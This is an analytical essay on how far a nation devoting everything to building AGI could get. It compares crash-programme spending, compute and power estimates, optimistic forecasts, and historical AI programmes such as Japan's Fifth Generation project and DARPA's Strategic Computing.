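# If a nation put everything into building artificial general intelligence: how far it would get, and how to reason about the question

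## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) at least as capable as people in all or nearly all cognitive work. A recurring thought experiment in writing about AI policy supposes that one country devotes every resource it can to building AGI. How far would that country get, and how soon?

The usual model for such an effort is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The second most common is Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both were crash programmes, state efforts that accept very high costs to save time. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI had come within reach of such an effort, and noted that some observers were already likening AI research to the nuclear physics of the 1930s. The US Department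 of Energy repeatedly made the Manhattan Project comparison in 2025, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which estimates how much computing power such a project could gather.

The question is a counterfactual, meaning it asks what would happen if circumstances were different. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still answer it differently if they assume different things about how much "everything" is, what would count as AGI, or what would have happened without the effort.

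### Three readings of "fully"

On the most modest reading, the country spends what past crash programmes cost. Levin and Maas put the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the American economy of 2020. Ordinary big science is far cheaper: by their figures, the Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year and the International Space Station $11 billion to $15 billion a year. They loosely define a Manhattan-scale AGI effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. It would aim to finish in about three and a half years, as the Manhattan Project did, or at most eight, as Apollo did.

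Berg and Ho give a higher figure for the Moon landing, about 0.8 per cent of GDP, because they count all of NASA in Apollo's peak period, including work unrelated to the Moon. Levin and Maas count only the Apollo programme. In the 2025 economy, Levin and Maas's share would be about $122 billion a year and Berg and Ho's about $244 billion.

On a second reading, "everything" means mobilisation on the scale of total war. The standard comparison of wartime economies is *The Economics of World War II*, edited by the economic historian Mark Harrison. According to a review of it, Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998), military spending in 1943 took close to half of national income in the United States and Japan, more than half in the United Kingdom, and about two-thirds in Germany and the Soviet Union. A state that mobilises on this scale takes goods away from civilians and moves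 workers out of their existing jobs.

Read literally, "fully" would mean 100 per cent, and no country could do it. The people who build the data centres have to eat, and so do the people who supply their food and electricity. GDP is also a flow, the value of what a country produces in a year, and much of it consists of things like hospital care, school lessons and the use of houses, which a government cannot transfer to a chip maker. Even the war economies stopped well short of 100 per cent. Statista's *Annual military spending as a share of national income* gives the highest shares only as over 70 per cent, for Germany and Japan in the war's final years. Japan kept going only by cutting deep into civilian consumption, according to the review of Harrison's volume at Danny Reviews.

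In the United States, a national effort would also start alongside a very large private one. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that US investment in AI will reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 per cent of GDP, rising to 2.5 per cent in 2027 and 2.8 per cent in 2028. The better-known figure of about $800 billion is the total capital spending of the largest American cloud companies, which overstates US investment in AI because some of that money is unrelated to AI and some is spent abroad.

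Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects spending at about twice that share of GDP, averaging 3.63 per cent a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Goldman Sachs' 1.8 per cent describes a single year early in the rise in spending, while Van Nieuwerburgh averages over a whole projected boom in which the United States completes 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and has more under way. His figure is for a scenario, and six months of revision raised it by nearly a third, from 2.8 per cent in a draft of March 2026.

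His historical comparisons are also rough. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports his September figures, in which American railways took 2.24 per cent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890. He has said that he compiled the historical numbers on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

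| Effort | Period | Share of national output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak | About 0.4% of GDP | Levin and Maas; Berg and Ho |
| Apollo programme | Peak | About 0.4% of GDP | Levin and Maas |
| NASA as a whole | Apollo's peak | About 0.8% of GDP | Berg and Ho |
| US interstate highways | 1956–1973, yearly average | About 1.6% of GDP | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft |
| US investment in AI | 2026 | 1.8% of GDP | Goldman Sachs |
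| US railways | 1870–1890, yearly average | 2.24% of GDP | EconoTimes |
| US AI build-out (projected) | 2025–2032, yearly average | 3.63% of GDP | Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft |
| War effort, US and Japan | 1943 | Close to half of national income | Times Higher Education |
| War effort, UK | 1943 | More than half of national income | Times Higher Education |
| War effort, Germany and USSR | 1943 | About two-thirds of national income | Times Higher Education |

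The rows are not measured in the same way. Some give a peak and others an average over decades, and the war figures are shares of national income, which is somewhat smaller than GDP, so they look higher than they would as shares of GDP. The gaps between the rows are too wide for these differences to explain. The Manhattan Project's share is less than a quarter of what Goldman Sachs expects US investment in AI to take in 2026, so a country that "fully" committed itself on the first reading would be promising less than American companies already spend. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that an effort of that size was effectively beyond the means of the private sector, which is no longer true. Spending on the scale of total war would be far larger. On Goldman Sachs' numbers the American economy produces about $32 trillion a year, and half of that is some $16 trillion, more in one year than Van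 Nieuwerburgh's entire eight-year build-out. Most of the extra spending that "fully" could imply lies between 4 and 50 per cent, and the only precedents in the table for spending at the top of that range are wars.

### Which AGI

Levin and Maas use the term "artificial general intelligence" for broad and flexible systems that are "at least at human level in every cognitive domain". This is a demanding target, because a system meets it only when it reaches human level even in its weakest domain. A system that outdoes the best mathematicians and programmers but cannot run a long project as well as a competent manager would not qualify.

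*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines AGI differently, as AI that can reason broadly across domains. Dafoe explicitly separates this from human-level ability. In principle, an AGI could reason less well than an adult, and a collection of narrow systems could be superhuman at many tasks without being AGI. He describes an argument that general reasoning at only a four-year-old's level might be enough to set off rapid progress, because the AGI could draw on a computer's memory, speed and stock of specialised programs.

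A national project could therefore succeed by Dafoe's definition and fail by Levin and Maas's. How many years separate the two milestones depends on whether general reasoning brings the other abilities with it. Dafoe found it plausible that it would, in which case a project would reach both at about the same time and the choice of definition would hardly matter. But he also described the AI of 2018 as vastly superhuman at some games and vastly subhuman at others, and expected such unevenness to persist. If it persists as AI approaches human level, a country might have broad reasoning long before it has human-level performance in everything. The phrase "all, or nearly all" makes the working definition closer to Levin and Maas's, though "nearly" allows a system to count as AGI even if it falls short in one skill.

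Governments may care about neither target. Dafoe also raised the possibility that AGI would be much harder to build than AI that is superhuman at hacking, surveillance or even invention. In that case, a crash programme could fail to produce AGI and still give the government behind it much of the power it wanted.

### Compute, progress and the baseline

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. They count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces one model. The run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate that Berg and Ho use. The largest run they knew of in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

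Berg and Ho's own sum shows how an amount of money becomes a training run. They suppose that the United States spends $244 billion a year, NASA's share at Apollo's peak, for three years, and then puts everything it has bought to work on one model for 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware. The bracket adds up three annual purchases, assuming that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. The figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the speed per dollar of NVIDIA's H100 chip, and 8.64 million is the number of seconds in 100 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation uses 40 per cent of their rated speed. The final 2 is there because the chips calculate twice as fast in a less precise number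 format. The result is about 5,700 times the computation that went into GPT-4. The calculation also assumes that chip prices stay on trend while one buyer takes an enormous quantity, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out such price effects.

The 30 per cent a year in that sum is hardware progress, which yields more FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which gives the same capability for less compute. Dafoe's example is a fairly simple change to a learning algorithm that massively improved performance on Atari video games. The two kinds of progress multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as much compute and better methods halve the compute a task needs, the same budget can do four times as much. A government can order chips directly, but it is much less clear whether it can order better methods, and counting FLOP can't answer that question.

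The last term is the baseline, which is what a country would spend and achieve without the national effort. The effort's effect is only what it adds to that baseline, which can be far smaller than the total. Berg and Ho estimate that their training run would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. They also think that pooling the country's scattered compute under one organisation, with little other help, would bring scaling forward by about a year. Around half of the gain therefore seems to come from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway.

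Baselines also change over time. The $244 billion a year in the sum was in line with what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on NVIDIA's AI hardware anyway. Goldman Sachs' total for 2026 is already more than double that, though it covers buildings and much else besides chips. Not all of this private capacity is used to develop AGI. Van Nieuwerburgh separates data centres that train models from those that serve answers to customers. A government willing to make customers wait could use some of the second kind for research without buying new chips, and a comparison of budgets wouldn't show the change.

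### Who asks, and what for

Dafoe's 2018 agenda called for models of the "AI production function", the relation between inputs (compute, talent, data, investment and time) and the resulting progress. He wanted to know how performance scales with each input and where the bottlenecks are likely to be. One of his questions is nearly the same as the thought experiment: "How quickly can these assets be bought?" People have asked that question for at least four purposes, not all of which need the same version of it.

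Some people who ask this question want an upper bound. Berg and Ho, for example, assume ample money and political support, look mainly at physical limits, and say they are neither predicting nor recommending a national project. They make generous assumptions deliberately, because if a country could not reach some level of compute by 2027 under those conditions, it will not reach it under ordinary politics.

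The exercise can also show which input is scarcest once money is no longer short. Dafoe gives a stylised case in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, min(X, Y, Z). Suppose X is insight, Y is compute and Z is data. With insight at 0 and the other two at 1, progress is 0, and a tenfold increase in compute leaves it at 0. Raising insight to 1 raises progress to 1. Real inputs can partly substitute for one another, so the true relation is probably less strict, but the example shows how a vast budget could buy almost no progress.

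Others are trying to judge what a rival could do. Dafoe wanted the inputs measured country by country, and singled out China as poorly understood and potentially pivotal. Levin and Maas similarly worried that one well-resourced state might reach AGI much sooner than its rivals expected. To judge this, an analyst needs to know what a rival would plausibly spend and whether anyone would notice. The most it could conceivably spend is of limited use here.

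Finally, governments have to decide whether to start. Levin and Maas imagine states repeatedly asking, "can we (for any amount of funding) sprint down a runway to AGI?" They use "runway" to mean the period when the remaining steps are clear enough for a massively funded project to finish them within a few years. They argue that cooperation between states may last only while the answer is no. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, made a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI its top recommendation. To decide whether to start one, a government has to weigh the difference from the baseline against the cost and how other countries would respond. An upper bound supplies none of these, and a figure Berg and Ho calculated under ideal conditions would be a poor argument for going ahead.

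### From money to advantage

For any of these purposes, the reasoning follows one chain, in which money buys inputs, inputs produce progress, progress leads to AGI, and AGI gives the country that holds it an advantage. Much can be lost between these steps. A huge order for chips may raise their price more than their number. A country may gather more chips and researchers than it can use, because nobody yet knows how to divide the problem among them. Progress may be quick in programming and slow in the other abilities that AGI requires by definition. Levin and Maas wrote that AGI could mean "geopolitical dominance" for the first state to have access to it, but the value of being first depends on how far behind the second country is and what it does once it sees the first one start.

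## The view that a determined nation could reach AGI within a few years

The most optimistic answer to the thought experiment is that a rich country could have AGI within a few years of deciding to build it. In Levin and Maas's terms, people who hold this view think the runway is already in sight. They believe researchers have the method, which is to train neural networks of the present kind with far more compute, and lack only the scale, which a state can buy.

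### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was also launching an AGI investment fund, gave the view its best-known form in June 2024, in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used in the largest training runs had been roughly tripling each year, which is about half an order of magnitude, and algorithmic progress had been adding about as much again. He called the product of the two effective compute. By his estimate, it grew by a factor of between 30,000 and a million from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, while OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright secondary-school pupil. He expected it to grow by another factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027, and models to improve by about as much again, probably surpassing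 experts with doctorates.

He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing practical limits on how a model can use its abilities. Examples include letting it reason step by step, use a computer, or work on a task for weeks. He thought these changes would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee.

He used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That is easier than doing all or nearly all cognitive work, but he expected AI to reach the harder target soon afterward, because millions of automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

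Aschenbrenner's main evidence was that the trend had often beaten expert opinion. When researchers released MATH, a set of hard problems from school competitions, in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of them, and the researchers doubted that larger models alone would get much further. The best score reached 50 per cent by mid-2022 and was over 90 by 2024. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but a weaker reason to think that the same trend extends from exam questions to whole jobs. Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison with schoolchildren flawed.

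A state could afford the sums involved. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he guessed that AGI would need a computing cluster costing about $100 billion, or less. The United States would spend more than that in a single year if it devoted the same share of GDP as it did to the Manhattan Project. The trillion-dollar cluster of his title was for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected. Such a cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of American electricity production. He thought electricity was a tighter limit than money, but that natural gas could supply enough, since 100 GW of gas-fired plants would cost about $100 billion and a plant takes around two years to build.

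*IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, describes the national effort. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than nationalisation.

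He answered doubts that Washington could move so fast by pointing to the spring of 2020, when officials played down the pandemic for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

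Aschenbrenner described all this as a prediction, not a proposal, though The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as both expecting the project and calling for it. That description seems right, since he also called the project the only sane option.

He wanted the state involved less for speed than because he thought companies could not stop China from stealing their models, and because he did not trust chief executives with what he expected to be the most powerful of all weapons. His trend lines describe private investment and reach AGI by 2027, before any government project would have had time to matter. His essays therefore support the claim that scale produces AGI much more than the claim that a national drive would produce it sooner.

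### Two proposals from Washington

All 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which put a Manhattan-style programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI first among its 32 recommendations. The commission's definition of AGI was demanding. The system would match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", so a country could have Aschenbrenner's automated engineer and still not have AGI by this definition.

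The commission asked that the executive branch get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked that the secretary of defense give items the project needed a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before lower-rated and unrated ones. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority for scarce materials. The recommendation included no budget or date.

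*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter behind the commission's recommendation, argued that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. It also found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument for spending as insurance, and it would hold even if nobody knew whether the money would produce AGI.

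Critics disputed the premise of a race. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence "threadbare". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Kyle Chan told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not AGI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that, a year after its AGI proposal, the commission was urging Congress to start a large initiative in quantum technology.

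The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view to Chan on China's aims. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from January 2025, it counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed to achieve AGI, both at institutes in Beijing, and no American equivalent. It proposed several parallel "moonshots". One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits would come quickly. A general would be in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020. A steering committee would start the work within six months, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital through cheap loans and guarantees.

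The think tank wanted several projects, arguing that the country could support more than one because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only scale is missing, since a government sure of its method would put every chip into one project instead of hedging across several approaches.

### What the money would buy

Berg and Ho calculated how much compute the United States could get for a given budget, and the research institute Epoch AI published their work in July 2025. Neither proposal includes such a calculation for a state. Theirs multiplies one factor at a time, as follows.

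| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| Three years at $244 billion, less a fifth for costs other than hardware | $586 billion of hardware |
| The same hardware at first-year prices, if a dollar buys 30% more each year | $779 billion |
| Times 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Times 8.64 million seconds (100 days) | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Times 0.4, the share of rated speed that chips achieve | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
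| Times 2, for the less precise number format | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The price in the third row is reasonable. It implies about $45,000 of hardware for each H100 chip, or over $55,000 with the other costs added. Aschenbrenner gets about $50,000 by assuming that a chip costs $25,000 and that chips are half the cost of a cluster. The last row is less certain, because a run that had to use the more precise format throughout would get only half as much computation. Halving the budget to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would also halve the result, to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

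Berg and Ho also estimated how many chips American companies would own anyway. They valued the existing stock of AI training hardware in the United States at $99 billion, based on NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 and the American share of the world's AI compute, and wrote off each year's chips over four years. They projected further purchases averaging about $230 billion a year. A government that pooled all this hardware would control the equivalent of 27 million H100s, compared with about 17 million from the budget in the table. The estimate may be low because it leaves out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

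They wrote that these 27 million chips would deliver about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. On their own assumptions they would not. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the more precise format, which gives:

27 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The chips would have to run at about 64 per cent of their rated speed, instead of 40 per cent, to reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The error matters little because the corrected figure almost exactly matches Berg and Ho's headline estimate, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Such a run would use about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3's and nearly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's.

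A simple calculation also supports the claim that this is about two years ahead of schedule. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year from Grok 3 in early 2025, the growth rate Epoch AI used in earlier work, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029, a little under two years after the end of 2027. With the lower figure of 1.2 × 10²⁹, the lead is about a year and a quarter.

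The gain from consolidation works in the same way. Companies divide the country's chips among themselves, and Berg and Ho estimate that putting them under one organisation would make the largest project four to five times bigger. At fourfold growth a year, that is slightly more than a year's growth. The think tank's parallel moonshots would lose this entire gain if the government split its chips evenly among four or five projects.

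Their dates assume a start in 2025. A later start delays whatever the government has to buy for itself, but it affects the pooling plan less because companies have kept buying chips in the meantime.

### Where the electricity figure goes wrong

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or about 1,400 watts per chip after adding 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, the whole fleet would need 38 GW. Berg and Ho assume that chips' energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, which cuts the total to about 18.5 GW. They then multiply by the 40 per cent utilisation to get 7.4 GW.

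That last step is a mistake because utilisation here measures arithmetic, and a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. The real load might be somewhat below 18.5 GW, since not every chip runs at full power all the time, but it would be far above 7.4 GW. Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent gives 27 GW, partly because he assumes smaller gains from better chips.

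With the lower figure, Berg and Ho could argue that power would hardly slow the project. American developers planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for the whole run. Alternatively, the project could enlarge a site already under construction and requisition electricity from nearby plants, which they estimate would take only about 2 per cent of generating capacity in Texas or 6 per cent in Pennsylvania. If the run needs 18.5 GW, the planned gas plants would supply less than half of it, and the requisition would rise to almost 10 per cent in Texas or 29 per cent in Pennsylvania. The site would also need well over the roughly 10 GW in the precedent they cite for concentrating power in a small area.

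This doesn't invalidate the compute estimate. A government could spread the run over several sites; Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for power. It could also switch on half the chips and run them for 200 days. Berg and Ho put the cost of the generating plant at about $8 billion, and even two and a half times that is small next to $244 billion a year. But we can no longer conclude, as they did, that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips for some time. Power could plausibly delay the run by several months, or longer if the new plants are finished late. Epoch AI found earlier that power plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build.

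### What could slow the project

Berg and Ho named other problems with their estimate besides the omitted price effects. The most awkward is that a war over Taiwan, the event most likely to prompt such a project, could also cut off its chips. War would give Washington a strong motive to mobilise, but it would also leave NVIDIA unable to deliver, because the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan.

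Some of the work also takes time that money cannot easily shorten. Before training a model 500 times larger than the last, developers run experiments at intermediate sizes to find out what breaks, and each has to finish before they can plan the next. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than expected. Even without such tests, a 100-day run that finishes by the end of 2027 has to begin by late September, with the last year's chips installed and working. If that run uses every chip, developers can't run other experiments until it ends. For these reasons, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is better read as a ceiling than as a central estimate.

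### From compute to AGI

Berg and Ho estimate how much computation a national project could use, but even at the ceiling they do not claim that a model trained with it would be AGI. For that, the optimist has to add an argument like Aschenbrenner's. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner expected companies to gain only two or three orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, plus about two more from better algorithms. With the same algorithmic gains, the national project would have six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, compared with his best guess of five for the companies. Six is also his highest estimate for the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Anyone who thinks five would be enough for AGI should think that a determined nation could build it.

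The view also depends on effective compute continuing to produce greater ability, including every kind of ability that AGI requires. Scaling laws describe the measured relation between compute and a model's prediction errors, but they do not show which jobs a model can do at a given level of error. Data could also run short. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Aschenbrenner noted that a large public crawl of the internet shrinks to about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. Repeating text helps for a while, but returns fall to almost nothing after about 16 passes. In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because of the data shortage, though he guessed that companies would find a way round it, perhaps by having models practise on problems and learn from their failures.

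Such a solution would itself be algorithmic progress, and he thought that algorithmic progress and unhobbling together might account for most of the gains on the current trend. A state that pooled every AI chip in the country would have more computing power, which drives the remaining gains, but it would still need researchers to find better methods at their past pace within the same few years.

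## The view that no sum is enough until the problem is understood

Some people think the size of the budget hardly matters until researchers have found the right methods. Levin and Maas, for example, think that even if the United States had put 40 per cent of its GDP into the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935. In 1932, James Chadwick had only just discovered the neutron and nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split, so an official with unlimited funds would not have known what to buy.

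By the end of 1942, it was much clearer what the Manhattan Project had to build. Physicists had discovered fission and calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Chemists had made plutonium, a second possible material for a bomb. In December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The remaining work was enormous, but the project's leaders could list most of it: enrich the uranium, produce the plutonium, learn to shape both metals, and design a device that would explode. They also hedged by building plants for three different ways of enriching uranium.

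Their list still had a serious gap. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would react too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. They had to reorganise the laboratory around a harder design, which used carefully shaped explosives to crush a plutonium core. So a crash programme can start without a complete plan, as long as the surprises are ones that many well-funded specialists can deal with.

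### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas say that the problem's "surface area" grew between 1932 and 1942, meaning that it became easier to divide into parts that people could work on at once. A problem with little surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the last, so adding thousands of researchers does little to speed it up. At the other extreme, scientists have answered every question and a state can finish by buying hardware. The runway begins somewhere between these extremes.

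In 2020 they saw three possibilities for AI. The field might still need basic research before it reached a runway, perhaps because nobody had yet discovered some of the elementary operations behind human thought. It might already be on the runway without knowing it. In that case, a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 fell short of human performance mainly because it was too small, and a state willing to pay for a larger one could overtake OpenAI. Or there might never be a runway. Development would continue at its usual pace until a single discovery, which cost almost nothing to apply, turned existing technology into AGI, and huge budgets would not have helped much at any point.

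They thought it most likely that the field had not yet reached the runway. Almost none of the leading researchers described AGI as fully theorised, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that larger models would be enough. No laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development. There were no credible rumours of a secret state project either. This evidence was indirect, because it showed what well-informed people seemed to believe about AGI, and they could all have been wrong.

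Levin and Maas had a weaker case against the possibility of no runway at all. They argued that this would be surprising, because all the most comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, were completed through large-scale engineering. But a list of megaprojects will only contain things that took megaprojects to build. The World Wide Web is a counterexample. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed it with virtually no financial support. He combined computers and networks that other people had already paid for, which is close to how Levin and Maas imagine AGI arriving without a runway.

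### Two programmes that started too early

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project and set up an institute called ICOT to run it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* gives the goal as a new computer technology for processing knowledge. The institute chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. It planned to run these programs on computers with many processors in parallel.

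John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, visited ICOT and predicted in 1983 how this would turn out. His draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* discussed a book that urged America to match the Japanese effort. He expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted the larger goal of intelligent processing because parts of it, such as common sense, required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who at ICOT was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

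He was right on both counts. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote that book, later evaluated the project with colleagues and found that the machines ran at about the planned speed, 150 million logical inferences per second, but that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The manufacturers who had lent their engineers lost interest. In June 1992 the government was offering to give the software away to anyone who wanted it, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

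Not everyone accepts that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its purpose was always basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it achieved this. Tick, who had worked at the institute, thought its subtler success was training a generation of computer scientists (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). It produced an unusually high share of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, as well as several professors, and it got engineers from rival companies talking to each other and to universities. These benefits were real, but they would not have satisfied a country that had paid for thinking machines.

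The American programme was larger and more explicit about its aim. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on the pursuit of machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993. Its managers wanted computers that would see, hear, speak and think like a person. They planned to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, then combine them in three military systems: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and software for managing naval battles.

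DARPA never got its thinking machine, and it cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The programme had relied heavily on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, but researchers could not combine these systems' abilities into one general-purpose system. Computer vision also fell short. Speech recognition did much better. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. The programme also helped prove that computers with very many processors could work, and it paid for a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured. A planning tool called DART helped move an American army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI.

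They conclude that a manager can plan something like the Apollo spacecraft because all the components exist or are within reach, whereas in research someone still has to invent them. McCarthy had made much the same argument in 1983, writing that an American AI programme could not be "an Apollo-style project" because nobody could predict which research would turn out to matter. DARPA's experience supports his view. Roland and Shiman mention that a movement to model computers on the brain's network of neurons influenced DARPA's programme in the late 1980s, then lost prominence before the programme ended. Today's AI descends from that work much more than from expert systems.

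These cases are weaker evidence about the effect of money. American GDP averaged roughly $5 trillion a year over the period, so DARPA's programme took about 0.002 per cent of it, one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share. Japan's programme took an even smaller share of Japanese GDP. Neither country came close to spending everything it could, so their failures cannot show that a much larger sum would also have failed.

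Researchers in the 1980s also lacked computing power. One of DARPA's most ambitious contracts was for a computer that would perform 100 billion operations a second in 1992. At that speed, the training run for GPT-4 would have taken more than six million years. An optimist could therefore say that computing power was the main thing missing, and that researchers would have found the right methods sooner if they had had enough of it to test them. That is plausible, but a government that had put its whole budget into AI in 1983 would still have had neither the chips nor a good reason to prefer neural networks to expert systems.

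### LeCun's objection

Language models have since acquired much of the everyday knowledge that McCarthy found missing, but Yann LeCun thinks they still lack the most important part, an understanding of the physical world. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence because they lack this understanding and are confined to language. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data how the world behaves and what an action would cause.

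He supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried roughly two megabytes a second to the brain:

25 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 75 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

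A small child has already seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He also points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show much on its own. Much of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what they saw the second before, so two megabytes of vision may teach far less than two megabytes of text. Children born blind miss almost all of this data and still grow up with human intelligence, though they learn about the physical world through touch, sound and movement. The calculation also counts only text as training data for models, but developers now train them on images too, and have them practise on problems and learn from the results.

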